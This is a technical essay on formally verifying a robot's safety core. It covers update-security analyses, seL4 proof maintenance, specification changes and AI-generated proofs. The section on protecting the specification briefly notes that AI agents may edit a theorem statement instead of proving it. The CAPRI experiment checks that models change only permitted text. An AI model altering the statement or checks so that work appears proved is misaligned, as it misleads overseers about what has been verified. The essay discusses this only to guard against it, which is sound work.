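Verified code can still follow a flawed protocol. To find such flaws, researchers write a model of the messages and give an imaginary attacker control of the network. The attacker can read, block, alter and invent messages, but can't break the cryptography without the keys. A tool then searches for a sequence of messages that violates a stated property.

*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) tests eight properties of Uptane 2.1, including resistance to freezing, rollback and malicious software, against nine kinds of attacker. Checking each combination of Uptane's four optional features separately would have raised the number of cases from 72 to 1,152. The team instead considered all the combinations together, using a method that identifies which missing features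 make an attack possible.

The tools finished 69 of the 72 cases and proved 14 free of attacks. They rediscovered all five known flaws and found six new ones, which could stop vehicles from installing new updates or make them install the wrong ones. Uptane's standards body confirmed the new flaws and suggested changes to the specification. The team concentrated on control units that do only partial verification, which strengthens the case for giving the robot's core a processor that can do full verification.

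An earlier analysis, Boureanu's *Formally Verifying the Security and Privacy of an Adopted Standard for Software-Update* (2024), had also found flaws, in Uptane 2.0. Lorch and colleagues report that some of the analysis's harder proofs ran for more than 20 hours or never finished.

A sound design can fail to protect a system when programmers leave part of it out. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study that turned attacks on an Uptane model into tests of real equipment. Uptane's defences worked, but freeze and spoofing attacks became possible when an implementation skipped steps such as checking expiry dates. The paper also describes a project that verified some properties of the code for an Uptane client, which ran in a protected part of a Raspberry Pi.

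Hagen and colleagues analysed UniSUF, a newer update design for vehicles. They report proofs that updates come from the right source, stay unaltered and can't return a vehicle to an earlier version. The abstract also lists a proof that the update process always ends, but the team later explains that they argued this without proving it mechanically. Their model assumes that an attacker can delay a message only for a limited time, so it doesn't cover one who cuts a vehicle off indefinitely. It also assumes that the vehicle already has a trusted root certificate, so it doesn't address how to replace one.

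| Work | Authorization | Completion | Safety of new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASU | Proved for the circuit, not for the updater's C code | Argued in prose | No |
| PURE | No: it confirms that an update arrived | No | No |
| DICE* | No: it identifies the device and its software | No | No |
| Cook and colleagues | No: memory safety of the boot code only | No | No |
| Lorch and colleagues | For a model of Uptane, against some attackers | No | No |
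| Hagen and colleagues | For a model of UniSUF | Argued only that the process ends | No |

### Updates that carry a proof

The last column is empty because an updater's proof can't cover releases that nobody has written yet. To fill this gap, a proof-carrying update includes its own proof of safety. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996 for small programs that users wanted to run inside an operating system's kernel. The program's author has to find the proof, which the receiving machine then only has to check.

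Suppose the warehouse robot never exceeds 4 m/s and its brakes deliver 2 m/s². At speed v, it must start braking at least 3 + (v² − 4)/4 metres from a person who is standing still. The maker writes a simpler core that starts braking at 1.5v metres. From the new code and the stored specification, the robot works out what the proof has to establish:

*For every v from 2 to 4, 1.5v ≥ 3 + (v² − 4)/4.*

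This rearranges to (v − 2)(v − 4) ≤ 0, which is true because the first factor is never negative in that range and the second is never positive. The update includes these steps as a formal proof, which the robot's checker confirms. If someone changes 1.5 to 1.4, the robot derives a different statement, which the old proof does not prove. The new statement is also false, since at full speed the core would start braking at 5.6 m when it needs 6 m.

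The robot needs to keep several things where an ordinary update can't change them: the specification, the facts it assumes about the brakes and processor, the program that derives the statement, the proof checker, the permitted axioms, the root keys and the rollback counter. When an update arrives, the robot should:

1. check the signatures, expiry dates and counter first, so that an outsider can't keep it busy with enormous proofs;
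2. derive the statement from the exact file it received;
3. check the proof within a fixed limit on time and memory;
4. install that same file in the spare slot, and switch to it only when the copy is complete.

A very small chip can't do all this. On CASU's test chip, even checking a public-key signature was impractical. A larger computer could check the proof and then send the chip an authentication code, but that computer and its secret key would become part of the core's trusted computing base.

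If the specification travels with the update, a thief with the signing keys can loosen the 3 m rule. Less obviously, the thief could keep the rule but state that the brakes deliver 20 m/s². The required braking distance at full speed then falls from 6 m to 3.3 m. A core that starts braking at 3.3 m has a valid proof, but the real robot crosses the 3 m line at about 3.8 m/s. The thief could also include two contradictory assumptions, which would make any statement provable.

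Storing the specification on the robot and requiring separate approval to change it block all three tricks. A thief could still exploit a bug in the proof checker, as the forged proofs against Linux did, or a gap in the specification, such as the lack of a requirement that the robot can still download another update. The specification should therefore require a working download routine, or the maker should keep that routine outside the part that the update replaces.

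## What it has cost to keep the seL4 proofs current

If a robot accepts only updates that come with a proof, its maker must produce a new proof for every release. The fullest record of how much work this takes comes from the operating-system kernel seL4. A team in Australia finished the kernel's main proof in July 2009 and has kept it up to date as the kernel has changed.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does little more than control access to memory and processor time, pass messages, and keep programs from interfering with one another. Everything else, including device drivers, runs outside it as ordinary programs. The warehouse robot could run its planner and its safety core on one processor, with seL4 preventing the planner from altering the core. The speed limit would then depend on seL4 being correct. *seL4*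 (Heiser, 2026) lists NIO's electric cars among the products that already use the kernel.

### How the proofs fit together

The main proofs connect four descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before. The choice of which program runs next shows the difference:

| Description | How the kernel chooses the next program |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any program that is ready to run, or stay idle |
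| Executable specification | Search the queues from highest priority to lowest and take the first program that is ready |
| C code | The same search, with pointers to lists in memory |
| Binary | The machine instructions that the compiler produces from the C code |

The team wrote the executable specification as a working prototype in the language Haskell, and a tool translated it into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, explain how they proved that the C code refines it. They defined a relation R that matches states of the C program (s) with states of the specification (σ), then proved this for every step the code can take:

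*If R(s, σ) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.*

If the C code and the executable specification start in matching states, the code can therefore never do anything that the specification rules out. A similar proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code does too.

Further proofs show that the abstract specification stops programs from changing or learning data without permission. The team could prove most of this about the specification, which is short, and then use refinement to apply the result to the code. The proof that programs can't change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team thought a direct proof about the C code would take.

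The original kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into proof work specific to seL4. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The team expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six person-years.

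### The price of five changes

The two papers give these figures for later work:

| Change | Time to build | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A small, local optimization | About a day | 2 to 3 days |
| A new system call that runs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls as a batch | One day | Under a person-week |
| A faster route for common messages | Not given | 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
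| Reply capabilities | Not given | About 1 person-year |

The size of a change is a poor guide to how long re-verification takes. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces altered 12% of the existing Haskell prototype and added another 37%. Reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code but took about a year to re-verify, when they would have taken about two months if the time were proportional to the size of the change.

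Klein and colleagues equate that year to 17% of the original proof effort, and the larger change to 32%. Both percentages imply an original effort of about six person-years, so they probably refer to the proof as it stood at the time rather than the full 11 person-years.

### Invariants and expensive small changes

The extra work comes from invariants, properties that hold before and after every kernel operation. One seL4 invariant is that no two objects overlap in memory. The team proved about 80 invariants for the executable specification, and invariants took 80% of the effort on the first refinement proof.

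Suppose the robot's core stores the distance to the nearest person, and one invariant is that this figure is never more than 50 milliseconds old. The braking code relies on the invariant, so it doesn't check the figure's age. An engineer then adds three lines that pause the sensor for half a second while it recalibrates. The lines may work as intended, but they make the invariant false. Every proof that used it has lost a premise, including proofs about unchanged code. The maker must either keep the robot still during recalibration or weaken the invariant and redo all those proofs.

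Reply capabilities caused this kind of trouble. A capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something, such as a piece of memory or a message channel. Creating or deleting one safely requires many conditions to hold, so the kernel originally did it only in carefully controlled places. A reply capability lets a program answer one message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it straight after use. The team therefore had to prove those conditions in many new places, where some turned out to be false. They then had to write special-case proofs or change invariants, and every changed invariant needed a new proof across the whole kernel.

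Invariants also help explain why large cores take so much more effort to verify than small ones. Each operation must be proved to preserve each invariant, so a core with 20 operations and 10 invariants needs 200 proofs. If both numbers double, it needs 800. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Dividing a specification of size n into k equal, independent modules would in theory reduce the effort from n² to k(n/k)², or n²/k. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, and such a division would help seL4 little because the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

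Even with experience, the work needed to update the proofs is hard to predict. Gerwin Klein (2015), who led the proof work, told seL4's mailing list that predicting it was "a bit of a black art". He said many cases were easy, but a change to something central could invalidate much of the proof. He also said the team tried to choose changes that suited the way seL4 already worked. The effort recorded for past changes therefore probably understates what an arbitrary change would require.

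### Merging code and proofs together

Developers first try new features on an experimental branch, a separate copy of the code that the team doesn't promise to verify. The team must restore the proofs when a feature moves into the main version, so developers discuss the move with the proof engineers first. After each recorded change, a server reruns the proofs and identifies the parts that fail. According to *Proof Robustness in the seL4® verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021), the server also records which version of the proofs applies to which version of the code. The robot's maker would need the same record to send each core with the right proof.

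Some of the upkeep is unrelated to new features. Klein and Kolanski list changes to the proofs themselves, such as making them run faster, and updates to Isabelle, which can break existing proofs.

Supporting different hardware multiplies the work. Andronick (2019), in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*, points out that seL4 has many proofs about many versions of the kernel, rather than a single proof. This is partly because a tool replaces the name of each setting in the C code with its value before compilation, so a line that compares a number with "maxIRQ" might compare it with 187 on one board and a different value on another. Settings can also remove whole blocks of code. The prover receives the resulting code, so each combination of settings looks like a different program. Klein (2025), in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, puts the number of possible kernels at 1,099,511,627,776,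 or 2⁴⁰, which is the number of ways to set 40 on/off switches.

In 2023, seL4 ran on 32 hardware platforms, but only six supported verification. Adding another took a few days to a few weeks and created another copy of the proofs to maintain. Checking one copy took more than six hours, and a fault could mean repairing many copies. Klein (2023), in *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs*, called such maintenance "boring and expensive".

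The team's remedy is to leave a setting as a symbol and prove the kernel correct for every value that meets certain conditions. For a new board, it is then enough to check that its values meet those conditions. By 2025, all the Arm platforms had verification support.

The robot's maker could do the same with the brakes by making their deceleration, b, a setting instead of fixing it at 2 m/s². The core would start braking 3 + (v² − 4)/(2b) metres from a person standing still, and the maker would prove it safe for every positive b. When heavier loads reduce b from 2 to 1, the maker changes the setting and the proof still applies. Someone must still measure b correctly, and the robot must protect the setting as carefully as the specification.

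### Features that wait for their proofs

A team that merges only proved code gives up some speed. The C code for the fast message route took 224 processor cycles before verification. The proof work exposed a few rare cases that the code handled wrongly, and the extra checks raised the figure to 259. Further optimization brought the verified version down to 227 by 2014, when the best unverified version took 188. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but many of its improvements were small or suited only one type of processor, so re-verifying the code to include them was often not worth the effort.

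Using a fifth more cycles would hardly affect the robot, but lacking a feature might. seL4's support for mixed-criticality systems (MCS) strictly limits how much processor time each program can use, which would stop a busy planner from delaying the core's command to brake. Researchers described the feature in 2018, but the proof that its code is correct was not complete until 2026, and then only for RISC-V processors. Until then, a maker who wanted these limits had to use a version of seL4 without that proof.

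### What the proofs cover now, and who pays

The proofs and specifications reached 480,000 lines by 2014 and about a million by 2021. Heiser now puts the proofs at well over a million. The C code has grown by only about a quarter. Much of the extra proof deals with security properties and additional types of processor.

The port to 64-bit Arm shows how long it can take to extend the proofs to another type of processor. In a comment on *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Heiser estimated that the correctness proof still needed a few person-years of highly specialized work, and said that the team did not yet have all the money for it. The team finished that proof in 2024. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced the last of the security proofs, which shows that programs can't learn one another's data without permission. This proof needed new techniques because data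 from one program can remain in certain processor registers after another program starts.

The proofs still cover only one processor core at a time. seL4 can use several cores with a lock that lets only one of them run kernel code at a time, but nobody has verified that version. Measurements in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) show the lock can add about 50% overhead to critical operations. The team is instead verifying a "multikernel", which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and needs no such lock.

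The order of this work depends largely on funding. In 2015, Klein told users that a request for a new verified feature had to come with enough funding. A 2022 roadmap by Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, listed funding for the first stage of the 64-bit Arm proof but not for the two refinement proofs. A donation from the company XCalibyte paid for the framework of the MCS proof, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*. The US defence research agency DARPA is paying to extend that proof to 64-bit Arm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also invested in seL4. A robot maker who chooses a processor that no sponsor is interested in may have to pay for the whole proof.

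### Checking the compiler's output

seL4's developers compile the C code with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no proof of correctness. The C standard is also ambiguous in places, so GCC's reading of a line may differ from the reading in the proofs.

Binary verification deals with both problems by checking the compiler's output each time. A tool uses automatic provers to show that the finished machine code refines the C program as the proofs interpret it. If GCC has made a mistake that matters, the check fails. This removes from the trusted computing base both the compiler and the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program. Building the tool took about two person-years. The check is automatic, so engineers can repeat it after a change. The first check found no real compiler errors, only small differences in how GCC and the proofs interpreted C.

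In exchange, people have to trust the comparison tool, the automatic provers and a formal model of the processor's instructions. Not every version of seL4 has a binary proof. Even where one exists, the proofs assume that several things work correctly:

- the hardware;
- the code that starts the kernel;
- the small amount of code written directly in machine instructions;
- the management of the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data.

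One of these assumptions failed in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in cache management on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough authority could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory that no longer had a valid address. The flaw was in every earlier version, including verified ones, but the standard tools for building seL4 systems don't give ordinary components the authority for this attack. On the robot, such a crash would stop the safety core too, so the motors should run only while they receive a regular signal from the core. A later release fixed more faults in code outside the proofs, several of them reported by the AI company Anthropic.

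Klein and colleagues count freedom from bug fixes as one of the savings of verification, and this has held up well for the proved code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in that code since 2009, although defects have appeared in every class of unproved code. The same page cites CompCert, a verified C compiler. By 2011, testers had spent six years of processor time on CompCert without finding a wrong translation in its development version. But a maker who uses seL4 must still plan for urgent updates, because the unproved parts can fail.

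### A guarantee that lapsed

seL4's timing analysis shows what can happen without continuous upkeep. In 2011, researchers calculated a safe upper limit on how long any kernel operation could take, the first such result for a kernel of this type. A robot needs a limit like this to guarantee that a command to brake takes effect in time.

seL4's worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis relied on Chronos, a tool its developers stopped maintaining, and on instruction timings that Arm stopped publishing. The kernel also kept changing. In slides for *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe (2026) dates the loss of a usable analysis to about 2017. seL4 therefore lost its hard timing guarantees, although its correctness proofs remained current.

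*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair. A recent graduate spent five to six months adapting another tool until it could process the whole kernel on RISC-V. The tool currently gives a limit of about 21 million cycles, but this is only a rough indication because the analysis uses made-up values for instruction times and for how often each loop repeats. The team expects to have sound instruction times in early 2027.

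Half a year of work is modest, but seL4 had no sound timing guarantee for about nine years. The robot's maker should therefore list every outside tool and data sheet that the safety case relies on, and decide in advance what to do if a supplier drops one.

### How far the record applies to other cores

The seL4 record shows that a skilled team can keep a large proof current for 17 years while the software gains features and moves to new processors. It is weaker evidence of how much work this takes, because the detailed figures cover only a handful of changes made by 2014 and many are rough estimates. The figures also predate the AI provers that researchers have since tested on seL4.

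The team had unusual advantages. It designed the kernel to be verified, wrote many of its own tools and could postpone awkward features. A robot maker may have to change a core because a customer, a regulator or an accident investigator demands it, regardless of the effect on the invariants. It may also struggle to hire experts, whose supply Klein still described as a bottleneck in 2023.

But a safety core can be much smaller than seL4. If its specification were a tenth of the size, Heiser's square rule would reduce 11 person-years to about six weeks. That estimate is probably too low, because the robot's proof must also cover brakes, sensors and moving people, none of which appear in a kernel's specification.

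The maker can still consult proof engineers before merging a feature, as the seL4 team does. Proof engineers can identify which invariants the change would break, which is a better guide to the proof work required than the number of lines.

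## Changing the specification without losing earlier guarantees

When engineers change seL4's code, any proof that no longer fits the code fails, which shows them what to repair. They get no such warning when they change the specification, so the new core can have a complete proof and still protect people less than the old one did. The robot's maker therefore has to compare the new specification with the old one, as well as prove that the new core meets it.

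### Stricter rules, new features and looser rules

A specification can be treated as the set of runs it permits, where a run is one complete history of what the robot does. The maker must prove that the new specification implies the old one, meaning that it permits no run the old one ruled out. Any core that meets the new specification then also meets the old one, so people keep every guarantee they had.

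Unlike a stronger guarantee, a stronger assumption makes a specification weaker. Suppose the old specification is "if A holds, the robot does G" and the new one is "if A′ holds, the robot does G′". The new one implies the old one if A implies A′ and G′ implies G. If a maker widens the robot's slow zone but adds the assumption that the floor is dry, the new specification is not stricter, because it lets the new core do anything on a wet floor.

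A maker that adds a feature has to prove that the system still meets the old specification when nobody uses the feature, and that the guarantees people relied on still hold when somebody does. Proving that the new system satisfies the old formula is not enough. Suppose a robot could originally only drive forwards, and its specification required a velocity v of at most 2 m/s near people. If the maker adds a reverse gear, the robot can reverse at 4 m/s near people and still satisfy the formula, because v is −4. The maker has to rewrite the rule to limit speed in either direction.

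A looser specification permits runs that the old one ruled out, so it cannot imply the old one. The maker must identify the goal that the old specification served and prove that the new one still achieves it. People must then decide whether they can accept losing whatever other guarantees the old specification provided.

### Raising the robot's speed limit

The robot may move at no more than 2 m/s within 3 m of a person. If the maker widens the zone to 4 m, the new rule implies the old one, since anyone within 3 m is also within 4 m, so nobody loses any protection. Deliveries take longer because a robot travelling at 4 m/s must now start braking 7 m from a person instead of 6 m.

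Raising the limit to 2.5 m/s is different, because a robot moving at 2.3 m/s two metres from a person obeys the new rule but breaks the old one. But the speed limit was only there to secure another guarantee. Suppose that guarantee was that a robot 3 m from a stationary person can always stop before reaching them. To stop from speed v, the robot needs v²/(2b) metres, where b is the deceleration of the brakes, plus the distance it covers before it reacts.

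| | Limit of 2 m/s | Limit of 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance with b = 2 m/s², ignoring reaction time | 1 m | 1.56 m |
| Longest reaction time that still lets it stop within 3 m | 1 s | 0.575 s |
| Stopping distance with b = 1 m/s², ignoring reaction time | 2 m | 3.13 m |

With normal brakes and no delay, the new limit still meets the goal comfortably. With loads heavy enough to reduce braking to 1 m/s², only the old limit meets it. The maker can therefore justify the higher limit only for lighter loads, a restriction that can't be found by comparing the two speed limits alone.

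The old limit also protected people in a situation that this goal leaves out. Suppose someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 m in front of the robot. With normal brakes and no delay, a robot at 2 m/s stops just in time, while one at 2.5 m/s hits the person at 1.5 m/s. The maker should state guarantees in terms of what people care about, such as whether the robot hits anyone, and prove them again after each change. It also needs to list every situation that matters, or it may prove a guarantee for one situation without noticing that the change weakened protection in another.

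seL4 has a gap of this kind between what its proofs cover and what its users need. Suppose the robot's core asks the kernel to wait for the next distance reading. The kernel suspends the core, runs other programs, and wakes it when the sensor program sends a message. The core's own proof treats this as one simple request that returns a reading. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap*, no published verification of an operating system has proved that a request behaves this way when it has to wait for another program. seL4's specification describes each entry into the kernel separately, and the group is working on a way to join these steps into the guarantee that programs rely on. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports proofs of some of the individual steps.

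### How a correct program can leak a secret

Proving that a new version permits only runs the old one allowed is enough for a speed limit, because anyone can check a speed limit against one run at a time. Removing permitted runs cannot create a violation. It is not enough for secrecy, as this example from Klein and colleagues, slightly reworded, shows:

- **Specification:** set v to 0 or 1.
- **Program:** if the secret bit is 1, set v to 0; otherwise set v to 1.

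The program is a valid refinement because it always does something the specification permits, but anyone who sees v can work out the secret. The specification allowed either value of v whatever the secret was, and the program removed the runs that prevented an observer from inferring the secret. An implementation can allow v to be 0, 1 or both for each of the secret's two values, which gives nine possibilities. In six of them, v reveals the secret at least some of the time.

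The computer scientist Carroll Morgan calls this problem the "Refinement Paradox". *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be too strong, because refinement is meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. This distinction is fair but easy to miss in practice. The specification above looks harmless because it never mentions the secret.

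A leak could also make the robot unsafe. If the planner learned the secret key that authenticates motor commands, it could drive the motors without going through the core. seL4's original abstract specification let the kernel run any ready program, so a scheduler could leak the key by running the planner early when a bit of the key was 1 and late when it was 0, and still satisfy the specification.

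### Making seL4's specification deterministic

The seL4 team wanted to prove confidentiality through the abstract specification, as it had done with integrity, the guarantee that programs cannot change data without permission. The team chose a definition of confidentiality that refinement preserves. Under this definition, a specification is insecure if any of its refinements is insecure, and the original specification did not meet it. The team had to remove every open choice whose outcome a program could see.

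The original specification left choices open in three main places: which program runs next, the order in which the kernel hands out certain hardware identifiers, and the order in which it deletes capabilities. Writing a separate deterministic specification would have meant copying about 98% of the old one and maintaining both. In *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, Matichuk and Murray instead put placeholders where the choices were. Filling the placeholders with "any allowed value" gives the old specification, and filling them with definite rules gives the deterministic one. A property proved for the version with placeholders holds for both.

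Before they had dealt with the scheduler, this approach altered about 2% of the specification. Adapting the existing proofs about the specification changed about 1,000 of 65,000 lines. The full job, which included repairing the proofs that connect the specification to the code, was much larger. The confidentiality work took 40.7 person-months:

| Task | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Making the specification deterministic and repairing the correctness proofs | 18.5 |
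| Building a scheduler that does not leak information | 1.8 |
| Proving confidentiality | 20.4 |

Nearly half the effort went into changing the specification and restoring guarantees the team had already proved. Klein and colleagues still considered this the right approach because they estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

Keeping the old specification also lets the team change the scheduler without proving integrity again, because integrity holds for every scheduler that this looser specification permits. Matichuk and Murray recommend proving each property for the most abstract specification that satisfies it. The robot's maker could likewise prove the speed limit without fixing the order in which the core reads its sensors, and fix that order only in proofs that need it.

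The new guarantee depends on new assumptions. A system must turn off all interrupts except the timer's, so a device driver has to keep checking its device instead of waiting for a signal. The system must also prevent programs from destroying communication channels that they share with others. If the robot's maker adopted the proof without changing the robot's configuration to match, the theorem would not apply. Klein and colleagues say that, apart from the changes to the code, the proof did not make seL4 more secure. It added evidence of the kernel's security and a precise account of how to configure it.

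The theorem also establishes very little about timing. Programs share the processor's caches, so the planner could time its own memory accesses and infer which memory the core had used. Sison describes a defence that divides some caches between programs, clears others when the kernel switches programs, and makes each switch take a fixed time. Researchers have built and tested this defence for seL4 and are working out how to verify it. Until it is verified, a maker that takes "confidentiality" to mean "the planner cannot learn the key" is relying on more than the team has proved.

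Other researchers have changed the definition of refinement instead. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* proposes a form of refinement in which the implementation may not reveal more hidden information to an observer than the specification did. Kammüller's *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) builds on this idea to set out conditions for secure refinement in the proof assistant Isabelle. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires the implementation to keep two properties if the specification has them. Roughly, the first is that a program's step may affect what an observer sees only if the program is allowed to send information to that observer. The second is that two states that look the same to an observer must still look the same after the same step. Together, these properties rule out forbidden information flows. This approach leaves more choices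 open in the specification, but every new release needs the extra proof.

### Where verified systems had bugs

How often do specifications go wrong in practice? Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

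| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and other software | 11 |
| Tools used for verification | 3 |
| Specifications, including the checks in a test program | 2 |
| The protocols that keep the servers consistent | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. They found 12 in a year of bug reports for four very different unverified systems. The study covers only three research prototypes, and the unverified systems were larger and had many more users, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The study is still good evidence that verification worked where it was applied.

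One of the specification bugs shows how an update could remove a protection without breaking any proof. A network sometimes delivers the same request twice. IronFleet's code detected repeats and carried out each request once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn the check off, and the system still passed verification. In a warehouse, a request to add one parcel to a count could then add two. The old code did more than the unchanged specification required, and users might have come to depend on that extra protection.

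IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification left this out, but they did not consider it a bug. They interpreted linearizability, the standard consistency guarantee, differently and pointed out that the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a code comment to clarify the limit.

The other bug was in a check for Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second user who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The check was supposed to confirm that the photo was there, but it tested whether the post was empty instead. The program had just established that the post contained "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

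### Protecting the specification

If the robot keeps the specification, its definitions and the permitted assumptions in protected files, its checker can compare each finished theorem with the protected statement. This matters especially with AI agents, which may edit a statement instead of proving it. But protecting the specification preserves only the requirements already in it, so it would not have caught IronFleet's missing requirement.

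When the specification has to change, a solver can search for a run that the new version permits and the old one forbids. This is more reliable than comparing the texts, because changing one digit can remove a guarantee, while a complete rewrite may leave the meaning unchanged. For the higher speed limit, the solver might return "2.3 m/s, two metres from a person", which a reviewer can judge without reading any formulas. If the solver proves that no such run exists, the new specification is at least as strict as the old one.

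The tool must report failure if the solver crashes or runs out of time. One of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found made IronFleet's build tool accept any program when the prover crashed, even one with a false assertion. To check secrecy, the tool would also have to compare pairs of runs.

The robot's maker should also test the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes random changes to code and checks whether it still passes verification. On three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find changes that disabled the check for repeated requests but still passed. The maker could similarly delete the code that brakes when a sensor fails, then verify the core again. If it still passes, the specification is missing the requirement to brake when a sensor fails.

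The maker can also test the specification by proving consequences of it and checking whether they make sense. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one operation could leave the counter at any value. They recommend that people who did not write the specification write such tests. The maker should also confirm that the specification permits some useful runs, because contradictory rules imply every old guarantee even though no working robot can satisfy them.

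Changes to the specification should need their own approval. Each release could include the specification's hash. If the hash matches the one stored on the robot, the usual two signatures might be enough. Otherwise, the robot could require four, including one from a safety engineer who has seen the solver's examples. The same rule should cover changes to the assumed braking strength and the definitions.

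### Why no proof can choose the specification

A proof connects one formal statement to another. The maker can prove that a limit of 2.5 m/s lets the robot stop within 3 m, but that proof doesn't establish whether stopping within 3 m is the right goal. The maker could derive that goal from a broader one, but the same question would then apply to the broader goal. Fonseca and colleagues note that even verifying whole applications would leave the top specification unproved. The seL4 white paper likewise calls the kernel "bug free" only with respect to its specification.

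In the warehouse, someone has to decide whether faster deliveries justify a robot that may hit a person who steps out 1 m ahead of it. Accident records and trials can help estimate how often people step out and how badly a collision at 1.5 m/s would hurt them, but they can't determine how much risk the workers should bear. The maker can present that choice to the workers and safety engineers as a specific collision at a known speed, which is easier to judge than a changed number in a formula.

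## Experiments with AI-written proofs for changed or unverified code

Once people have settled the specification, someone still has to prove that the new core meets it. On seL4, this took about a year for a change that affected less than 5% of the code. AI systems can now do much of this work, but researchers have tested them on three separate tasks. In some tests, the model has to prove a known theorem without seeing the existing proof. In others, it has to repair a proof that has stopped working. The most ambitious projects start from code that nobody has verified.

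An upgrade to the robot's core usually requires repairing existing proofs, or writing a new one if the maker has rewritten the code. It never requires proving a theorem again when the first proof still works. Researchers test models on re-proving such theorems because the results are easy to score, and a model that fails is unlikely to manage repairs or new proofs.

### Finding seL4's proofs again

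Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained AutoReal-Prover, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 explanations of single steps in seL4's proofs. The model receives a theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier results, then writes the whole proof without consulting Isabelle along the way. It proved 341 (51.67%) of 660 theorems drawn from all ten categories of seL4 proof. The best earlier result was 27.06%, but GPT-4 achieved it on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. AutoReal-Prover also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects outside seL4.

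He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, had a small model suggest one step at a time and combined it with older tools:

1. Isabelle tries each suggested step, and a program attempts to mend the ones it rejects, for example by swapping in a similar lemma.
2. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard any line of attack that has led to a false statement.
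3. The search continues from the most promising position. If it gets stuck, Isabelle's own automatic prover makes a last attempt.

This system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark, where an earlier project had proved 88 of 1,077. Experts working with it had to write 71.1% less proof on average. The large general models of the time did badly without such help. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed on a theorem whose human proof has three steps, even after several rounds of error messages.

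*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that needs no training. The system looks for old proofs that passed through similar intermediate goals and adapts their next steps. On 223 seL4 theorems, its largest gain over an earlier system was 26 percentage points, or 186% in relative terms, which implies that the share of theorems proved rose from about 14% to 40%. The models tested included the older GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1, so the result is better evidence for the search method than for what AI can do now.

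All these tests are easier than an upgrade in one important way, because the model receives a statement that somebody has already proved. After a real change, some of the old statements are false. With seL4's reply capabilities, the team had to find out which conditions no longer held and what should replace them. A 71.1% reduction in the whole job would have cut that year to about three and a half months, but nobody has shown that the reduction extends to this part of the work.

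A success rate per theorem can also make a release look closer to ready than it is. If a change to the robot's core breaks 20 proofs and the AI repairs 77.6% of them, four or five remain broken, and they are probably the hardest. A robot that requires a complete proof can't install the core until experts have repaired those too.

### Repairing proofs without changing the theorem

In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to those of an upgrade. They collected twelve failed proofs from four of their own Isabelle projects. Six had failed during real development and were later repaired by people. They made the other six by deleting the bodies of working proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to repair each proof three times under each of five workflows, for a total of 180 runs.

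A repair had to pass two independent checks. Isabelle had to accept the new files, and a separate program had to confirm that the model had changed only what a written contract allowed. The contract marks the text the model may edit. Everything else must stay byte-for-byte identical, so even harmless reformatting there fails the check. The contract also bans commands that let a proof skip a step.

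| What the model could edit | Error message supplied | Attempts | Valid repairs out of 36 | Accepted by Isabelle but outside the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | No | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| Whole file | From the start | 1 | 24 | 0 |
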